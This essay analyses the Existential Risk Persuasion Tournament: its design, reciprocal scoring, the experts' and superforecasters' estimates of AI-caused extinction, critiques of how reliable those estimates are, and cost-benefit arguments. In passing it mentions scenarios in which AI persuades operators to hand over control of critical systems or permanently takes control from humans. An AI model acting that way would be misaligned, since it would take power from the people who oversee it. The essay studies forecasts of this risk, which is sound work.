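# What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows about measuring AI-risk probabilities

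## How the tournament worked and what it found

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest, from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about two years. Both groups estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes were to wipe out humanity by 2100, then spent months debating their answers. The final median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that "neither side materially moved the other's views".

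### Why FRI ran it

Before 2022, there were few estimates of the probability of human extinction. The best known came from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) includes a table of personal estimates, among them a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. Others had published their own figures in papers, op-eds and blogs, and attendees of one conference had given quick estimates in a survey. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director at FRI, described this lack of estimates in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters, could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group about all these risks together. In the summer of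 2021, they applied for a grant to make one.

Karger found that "risk from AI" could mean anything from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone, so people who seemed to disagree might be answering different questions. FRI spent about six months writing definitions, some three pages long. For the tournament, extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Ord's 10% can't be compared directly with the tournament's figures, because his "existential catastrophe" includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, not just extinction, and his estimate runs to a later date.

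FRI also wanted to test a method for handling a problem that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described in the design proposal *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Questions about 2100 matter a great deal but nobody can score them for decades, and the questions about next year that organisers can score rigorously may have little bearing on extinction. The XPT asked both kinds. Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, including one on the cost of the largest AI training run.

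### Who took part

FRI's posts give different breakdowns of the 169 participants. The post on the AI results, co-written by Rose Hadshar, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the post on biological risks, co-written by Bridget Williams, lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second breakdown must be right, because the tables in the AI post show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

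The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose the experts from about 500 applicants, whom it had reached through academic labs, companies, think tanks and its own professional contacts. Analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history. Because AI had the largest share of the questions, FRI took more experts on AI than on climate change, for example. About 30 AI experts answered the AI risk questions, while Karger recalled only ten or so nuclear specialists. Karger calls the group a convenience sample, made up of people willing to give four months to the project. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, FRI's July 2023 launch post, pointed out one consequence: about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

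Self-selection could also have had the opposite effect. Karger suspects that some of the most alarmed experts stayed away because they preferred to work on reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him that they saw no real danger and would not enjoy forecasting it. Neither median is therefore a reliable estimate of what AI experts or superforecasters in general believed in 2022.

### Stages and prizes

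In the first stage, participants made their forecasts alone. FRI then put them in teams to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts, with superforecasters in some teams and experts from all the fields in others. In the third stage, FRI merged these into mixed teams, where superforecasters and experts might have to explain their forecasts to each other. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members made their final changes. Participants worked in writing on an online platform and gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage. These reasons came to more than five million words.

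To reward persuasion, FRI gave cash prizes to the forecasters who, by their teammates' vote, had written the most useful comments and explanations. For the short-run questions, it set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters get their highest expected reward by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Such a bonus would not work for questions about 2100, because ten dollars promised that far ahead will not make anyone think harder today, and no one would be alive to receive it after extinction. FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

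### How reciprocal scoring works

Suppose five superforecasters privately put some risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 5%, so their median is 0.4%. Two other participants, Dana and Elias, have to predict that median without seeing the five answers. Dana predicts 0.5% and Elias predicts 3%, so they miss by 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a prize inversely proportional to the squared distance between a prediction and the other group's median. Under that rule, Dana earns (2.6 ÷ 0.1)² = 676 times as much as Elias. The prize doesn't depend on the true size of the risk, so Elias earns less even if he sincerely believes the risk is 3% and is right.

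The 2021 paper uses a toy case to show why a game like this can produce careful forecasts rather than just good guesses about what other people will say. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because once the other two have settled on a number, nobody gains by choosing a different one. Now suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that such a person is in the game. If everybody also expects serious modelling to lead to the same answer, Bob and Charlie have to do it to match Anna, and only the 500 million equilibrium remains.

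The method depends heavily on that last condition. On AI extinction, serious and well-informed people reached different answers, so a participant in the XPT had no single result of honest effort to aim for. Karger and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased does best by predicting the bias. A forecaster who has found an obscure but important article has reason to ignore it, unless someone in the other group has probably found it too. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

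The method has experimental support on questions with known answers. The same paper's first study divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One simply gave forecasts, one earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. But the questions resolved soon, and nobody has shown that the result holds for forecasts eighty years ahead.

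In the XPT, participants first stated their own belief about each long-run risk and then separately predicted the answers of the experts and of the superforecasters. The financial incentives applied to the predictions, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the report mainly uses the unincentivised beliefs. Hadshar describes the tournament's forecasts as incentivised, which is true of the exercise as a whole but not of the headline figures.

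### The estimates for 2100

The table gives the final medians. In the first two rows, "Experts" means all the experts, and in the other rows it means only the specialists in the relevant field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 |
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
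| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | about 1 | almost 0 |

Forecasts varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show.

People often confuse the figures for extinction from any cause, 6% and 1%, with those for extinction from AI. Karger did this at one point in the interview while speaking from memory, though he had given the correct AI figures earlier in the conversation. The mistake is easy to make because 6% was also the AI experts' median for AI extinction at the start of the tournament, before any discussion.

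Natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, serve as a control in this table. Experts did not give them higher probabilities than superforecasters did, which suggests that experts don't simply give bigger numbers whenever a question is about the end of the world. Karger's explanation is that the geological and astronomical record supplies a base rate, a frequency from the past that both groups could start from; there is no such record for AI.

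In its launch post, FRI named AI as the topic on which experts and superforecasters were furthest apart in percentage points, and nuclear war as the one on which they were most alike. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear war differ by only half a percentage point, but the experts' estimate is more than seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as for AI. Which comparison matters depends on how the probabilities are used. An official who multiplies each probability by the harm from extinction will get a result seven or eight times larger from the experts' estimates, for both risks. An official who acts on any extinction risk above 1% will not act on nuclear war whichever group is right, and will act on AI only if the experts are right.

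The superforecasters thought that nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

### How the gap changes with the date

For AI extinction, the disagreement looks very different at each of the three dates.

| AI extinction by | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
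|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.6 |

The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' medians shrinks for later dates, while the percentage-point gap grows. For 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million and the experts' was one in 5,000, a 200-fold difference but a gap of only about 0.02 percentage points. Going by the medians, the superforecasters put more than nine tenths of the century's risk after 2050, compared with a bit under two thirds for the experts.

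Some of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts comes from timing. The superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive later than the experts did, though not by much: their median date for an advanced AI system, defined in the question by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave forecasts on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which still left a sixfold difference.

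Part of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how such systems would affect the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that global output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

### Worry, accuracy about others, and persuasion

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological threats. Karger suggested several explanations to Rodriguez and Harris. Some people may see the world as fragile and others as resilient, and one of the two groups may be right. The risks may be connected, for example if better AI makes it easier to design a pathogen. Or some participants may be more pessimistic than others. The correlation fits all three explanations equally well, so it doesn't show how much of an AI estimate reflects beliefs about AI specifically.

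Forecasters with high intersubjective accuracy, meaning they were best at predicting other participants' answers, gave lower estimates for every source of risk. For AI extinction by 2100, the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. If people who predict others' answers well also predict the future well, this favours the low estimates. But the top fifth of experts was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters got their better scores by predicting other superforecasters, and did no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another. The journal paper also reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated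 how worried everyone else was.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts gave a median probability of 6% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, with nearly all the movement on the experts' side, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from about 12 times. Karger is reluctant to attribute the change to persuasion. News during those months may have had an effect, and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, which makes the first and last medians hard to compare. FRI ran a further project to study why argument did so little.

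### What the tournament did not ask

The XPT defined catastrophe and extinction by numbers of deaths and survivors. It had no question about a future in which people stay alive but permanently lose control of their affairs to AI systems, or to a small group who command those systems. Many people who worry about AI have this outcome in mind as much as extinction, and it fits Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. In the tournament, it would not have counted as a catastrophe unless a tenth of humanity also died within five years.

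The omission affects how to read the low numbers. According to Hadshar, teams that argued for a low risk of AI extinction relied heavily on the logistical arguments that killing everyone would be extremely difficult and that an AI system would have little reason to devote resources to hunting down millions of people in remote places. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will fall below 5,000, but they give little reason to doubt that AI could take control of governments, armies and supply chains, since a system could do that without killing people in remote places. A superforecaster could therefore have thought permanent loss of control fairly likely and still have answered 0.38%, and the tournament's data don't show how many did.

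## The case that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore the tournament's figures for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction from AI well enough for a state to act on it. They call the XPT the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, and they do not object to academics or companies making such forecasts. They also accept that people can sensibly give probabilities to one-off events.

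They hold states to this standard because of the liberal democratic principle that a government should not restrict people's actions based on a contested belief that a reasonable person could reject. Anyone can ignore a tipster's odds on the Kentucky Derby, but a government that restricts the open release of AI models takes something from the people and companies who would have used them, so it owes them a reason. If that reason is a forecaster's 3% estimate, the forecaster has to be able to explain how they arrived at it.

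### Where a probability can come from

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, so Narayanan and Kapoor treat reliability as a matter of degree. Estimates from two sets of accident records might differ by 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events, but Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which would have been unprecedented, belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent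 AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

A good model can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid destroying civilisation, even though nobody has seen it happen. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can plot how often impacts of each energy occur and extend the curve to sizes nobody has seen. They can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out the energy at which dust would darken the skies long enough for agriculture to collapse worldwide, and read from the curve how often such an impact should happen. Impacts on the Moon provide a longer record, which the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used in 2022 to put the odds of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about one in 300 million, according to ScienceAlert.

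Estimates of extinction risk depend on the physics as much as on counts of past events. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, uses terrorism to show this. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the death tolls followed a regular curve, and extended the curve to cover the whole human race. The result was a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal recommends not taking this very seriously. The real attacks cover three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in deaths, and the extension covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer a thousand times smaller, and the slope had already changed a lot within the 50 years.

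There is even less data on AI. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computation AGI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids. The assumptions also have no bearing on whether anyone could control the resulting system. A better model wouldn't settle the matter either, because a careful forecaster also has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and that chance can't be calculated from the model itself.

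A commenter on the essay pointed out that "the risk if nobody acts" has a clear meaning for asteroids, which approach whatever people do, but not for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable so that people will buy them. This makes the XPT's figures harder to use. An official deciding whether to spend money on AI safety needs to know whether a superforecaster answered 0.38% because they thought AI wasn't very dangerous, or because they thought it was dangerous and expected people to spend heavily on making it safe.

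### How widely the answers differ

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters are guessing, because they have no past cases and no model to work from. The guesses in the XPT varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, the 75th percentile was 1%, and the 25th was too close to zero to see on FRI's graph. The 75th-percentile expert's estimate was therefore at least 100 times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's.

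That comparison sets a high answer from one group against a low answer from the other, so a large gap was to be expected. But the experts disagree almost as much among themselves, since their high answer of 12% is 48 times their low answer of 0.25%. The two groups' medians are only eight times apart, so anyone who knows only the medians will underestimate the disagreement.

titotal also downloaded the raw data and plotted each answer separately. The highest of the 88 superforecasters' answers for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, a spread of 11 orders of magnitude. This leaves out the superforecasters who answered exactly zero. Zero has no place on a logarithmic scale, so titotal drew those answers at one in a quadrillion and excluded them when calculating standard deviations. The AI experts' answers for 2030 ran from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

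The spread of eleven orders of magnitude exaggerates the disagreement. It depends on just two people, and very low answers can differ by huge ratios while meaning nearly the same thing. Someone who answers one in a million and someone who answers one in a trillion both mean that it won't happen, and no sensible policy would treat the two answers differently. The gap between 0.25% and 12% is much smaller on a logarithmic scale but matters far more, because an official could reasonably act on 12% and not on 0.25%.

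Narayanan and Kapoor also examined the participants' reasoning and found that it wasn't based on quantitative models, especially when it concerned what would happen once powerful AI existed. Participants speculated that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or seek resources in space and leave Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think forecasters' hunches about these scenarios are more credible than anyone else's.

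### Whether a track record could expose inflated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't reveal the error that matters most here, which is giving very small risks far too high a probability. If they are right, past accuracy is a weaker reason to trust forecasters who can't explain their numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, and questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event also gets 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider two ways to score the forecasts. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They estimate that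 F would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect in practice that G inflates small probabilities.

These numbers depend on an assumption that is easy to miss: F and G answer different sets of questions. The recalculation that follows is new, and it shows how much depends on this. The number of questions needed is roughly

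N = 1.645² × V ÷ d²

where d is F's average advantage per question and V is the variance of the difference between their scores. With the logarithmic score, d is only 0.000025, because G errs on just one question in a hundred and usually not by much. When they answer different questions, V is about 0.5, nearly all of it luck about which events happened. N is then about two billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure is lower because they worked only with orders of magnitude and left out the constants.

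If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they give the same forecast and get the same score whenever the true probability is above 1%. V falls to about 0.000025, and N to about 110,000. About 1,100 of those questions concern events with a true probability under 1%. The rest don't affect the comparison, so an organiser who asked only about such events would need about 1,100 questions.

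| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F outscores G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, recalculated with the constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, only events under 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is approximate. Only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen, and the formula is less accurate with so few, so the real requirement is probably somewhat higher.

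Greatly inflated probabilities are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of that would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the record would count heavily against the forecaster. If the forecaster had said 3% every time, about 100 events would be enough. But distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million this way would take about 30,000 events. A record could therefore expose a habit of giving 3% to near-impossible events, but it would be little help in deciding which of the lowest superforecasters to believe.

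So the mathematics doesn't rule out a test. The practical obstacle is finding several hundred rare events that resolve soon enough and resemble AI extinction closely enough that skill at predicting them implies skill at predicting it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes a similar problem in national security, where the events officials most need to predict are too rare for easy statistical evaluation, and officials seldom state explicit probabilities anyway. Superforecasters earned their reputation on other kinds of question. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), replying to critics led by Nassim Taleb, wrote that assessing extreme risks "never was the goal" of the forecasting research. Its purpose was to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that resolve quickly.

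A few partial substitutes exist. *Long range subjective probability*, another paper from Tetlock's research, scores forecasts about changes in national borders and in which countries have nuclear weapons. Such changes are rare, but the questions date from 1988 and 1997 and only became fully resolvable in 2022. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that researchers could use death by lightning or by a falling fridge, where the true frequencies are roughly known, though accuracy on those questions may not carry over to AI. Smaller disasters caused by AI might be a closer match. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters predict losses from AI starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size, which might provide evidence about larger ones. titotal doubts it, because AI has caused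 too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's technology instead of the future systems that people worry about.

The XPT's short-run questions haven't helped either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on them and their beliefs about existential risk.

### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

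Nobody can check whether the forecasts are inflated, but the most dramatic evidence that they may be comes from a survey in which FRI put the tournament's main questions to 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then asked the same people again, this time giving them ten examples of known probabilities and having them fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning at some point in life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Some accounts, including titotal's, mistakenly compare the original 5% for extinction from any cause with the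 later 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, and either could have affected the answers. When FRI repeated it without the least likely examples, several respondents picked the lowest remaining number. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that people gave lower average estimates of avalanche risk when they answered in frequencies than when they answered in percentages. titotal adds that percentages may also act as an anchor, because in everyday life they nearly always lie between 1 and 100. The survey therefore shows that people's 2% estimate was not a stable belief, but it doesn't show that they really believe the risk is 1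 in 30 million.

As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not tried the test on experts or superforecasters. One FRI employee, commenting on its launch post, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A commenter replied that the effect could be much smaller and still matter. If the superforecasters' median for AI fell by three orders of magnitude instead of nearly six, it would be about 1 in 260,000. Wording does affect experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions in the form "by what year is there a 50% chance?" and others in the form "what is the chance within 25 years?" The two forms are logically equivalent, but they led to different answers on every prediction question. Those answers were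 about dates, though, not tiny probabilities. FRI has since begun a larger experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about unlikely events. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts than others.

Participants may also have anchored on each other's numbers, or on older ones. The XPT's background material included previous expert estimates where these existed. Karger remembers an expert who relied on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster who answered that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence. titotal describes how a number like 5% can become the moderate position after a prominent thinker proposes it and others defer to it. If the thinker had said 0.1%, the community might have settled there. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the published XPT medians will have the same effect, especially under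 reciprocal scoring.

Modesty can also push estimates up. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and, to avoid sounding overconfident, gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Something similar may have happened in the XPT. Both groups put extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which is 12,000 times Salotti's figure for asteroids. The difference might come from volcanoes and natural pandemics, or from a reluctance to write down very small numbers.

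The participants may also have been a biased sample. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that among those who work on AI safety a high estimate can be a sign of commitment to the cause. They suspect a milder bias among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism. In the XPT, however, the experts were far more likely than the superforecasters to have attended effective altruism meetups. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit study that uses the XPT's figures, cites signs of pessimism among the people with high estimates as one reason to prefer the superforecasters. These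 selection effects, though, explain the experts' estimate of 3% better than the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring is weaker. They think an unsure forecaster will report the high end of a range to be safe, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. In a note, they concede that such a forecaster does best by reporting the average. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million and gives a 10% chance that it is 5% has an average estimate of about 0.5%. That looks inflated next to one in a million, but it is the correct probability for that person to act on. In any case, forecasters were not rewarded under any scoring rule for the beliefs that the XPT reported as its headline figures.

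Some errors make estimates too low. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver treated the stages as more independent than they were, and forecasters can easily make the same mistake with a long chain of steps leading to an AI disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately set aside underestimation. They say that people use high estimates to argue for restrictions, so high estimates are the ones that need justification.

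### Replies

Karger replies to the critics that people who debate policy rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. Speakers at congressional hearings assume that the risk from AI is big enough to matter, but they rarely say how big it is. He compares the XPT to surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. Once the numbers are public, people can say whether they are more or less worried than the experts, and others can see how opinion changes. Some forecasters add that words are no clearer than numbers, because readers interpret a word like "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use themselves, in different ways. Two people who give 0.1% and 10% can also say in advance how much a major AI-assisted cyberattack would change their estimates, and others can check whether they follow through if one happens.

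This is a good reason to ask people for numbers, even if the numbers are wrong. But it doesn't justify the numbers themselves, because stating a guess clearly doesn't make it better supported. Numbers also don't always make a person's view clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%, five times the AI experts' median.

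Harford makes a different objection, which would apply even to an accurate probability. He tells of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may well have been right, but it didn't help them because they hadn't asked whether people would use that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, an official who learned that the risk from AI was exactly 1% wouldn't know which systems were dangerous or what to do about them.

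The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion came from another of their readers, who asked whether uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their point about the burden of proof answers the objection only in part, because it is a view about who should bear the consequences of ignorance. Someone who thought AI companies should bear them could start from the same ignorance and favour restrictions.

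Their practical advice is more cautious. They warn against multiplying an unsupported probability by an enormous loss, which they compare to Pascal's wager. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

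## The case that even the low estimates justify action

Some people who worry about AI think governments can act without deciding whose forecasts to trust. Even the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, gave a median probability of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Governments spend money on much less likely dangers. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to practise deflecting one, on a mission that cost about $325 million. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from natural causes other than disease, including asteroids, at 0.0043%. If the asteroid mission was worth paying for, the argument goes, AI deserves serious attention whether the experts or the superforecasters are right.

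The comparison is not quite fair, because an asteroid is far more likely to destroy a city than to end the species, and NASA's work protects against both. NASA also knows roughly how to deflect an asteroid.

A forecaster who had worked on the XPT made a similar argument in a forum discussion. The forecaster wrote that a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction "is likely worth spending some small portion of world GDP on preventing", and the world spends very little on AI safety by comparison. The forecaster thought it "a big mistake" to call this Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that it outweighs the tiny chance that the promise is true. But this depended on the 1-in-1,000 estimate being fairly robust, and the forecaster conceded that the case for trusting superforecasters on this question was not very strong.

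The forecaster took the threshold of 1 in 1,000 from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. They use 0.1% as a deliberately cautious estimate of the risk from AI, about a quarter of the superforecasters' median. They also have to assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

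*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's blog post, sets a different threshold. It says precautions are urgent if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will build a technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. That 1% is the chance of building superintelligent AI, not the chance of extinction, so it can't be compared with the 0.38% extinction estimate. The closest XPT question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance. AGI is easier to build than superintelligence, so their 2022 estimate for superintelligence would probably have been just below the post's threshold.

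### How participants divided imaginary money

Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the different risks, and how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers. Hadshar reports that in both surveys, the experts and the superforecasters each gave AI the largest share of the money and of the researchers' time.

In a third question, they had to divide $50 billion as if nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. The experts again put AI first. Before the tournament the superforecasters did too, but afterwards they put nuclear risk first and AI second. Both groups also gave AI a smaller share than on the other two questions. Hadshar attributes the difference to the superforecasters' view that nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but that AI was short of money in 2022.

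These answers show that someone can give AI risk a low probability and still want to spend the next dollar on reducing it. But the questions only let the superforecasters choose between risks, with no option to give the $10,000 to something else, such as a hospital, so the answers don't show that they wanted governments to spend more.

The superforecasters also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Their median forecast for AI, 0.38%, was about five times their median for nuclear war and 88 times their median for natural causes other than disease. If they inflated every small probability by the same factor, as critics suspect, 0.38% would be too high but the ratios would still be right. The ratios could then help someone divide a fixed budget between risks, but not decide how big the budget should be.

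### What a small reduction in risk is worth

With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. In both cases, AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

Governments already have rules for valuing the deaths a policy is expected to prevent. US transport officials, for example, assign each one a dollar value, called the value of a statistical life, when they consider a safety measure. Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that governments would spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters if they applied this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

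*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a blog post, applies their method to the superforecasters' medians. It uses population projections for 2100 to convert the 0.38% into 39 million expected deaths worldwide, including 1.5 million in the United States. A programme that cut the risk by 1%, from 0.38% to 0.3762%, would save 15,000 American lives in expectation, worth $105 billion at $7 million each. Most of those lives are far in the future, and discounting at 3% a year until 2100 reduces their value to $10.5 billion. The US government should therefore be willing to pay up to that amount for the programme.

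The result is proportional to the probability. With the experts' 3%, the same programme would be worth about $83 billion, and with one in a million it would be worth less than $3 million. At a discount rate of 7% a year, which the author also tried, the $10.5 billion falls to about $540 million. This twentyfold drop is larger than the eightfold gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians, so an official using this method would do better to settle the discount rate before the probability.

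### Two studies that reach different answers

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) is a good test of the claim that it doesn't matter which group is right, although it uses the XPT's forecasts about biological risks, not AI. Clancy asks whether faster science would do more harm than good once people can engineer dangerous viruses. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. Engineered pandemics would cancel out the benefits of faster science if they killed about 0.15% of people every year, and the XPT forecasts imply far fewer deaths.

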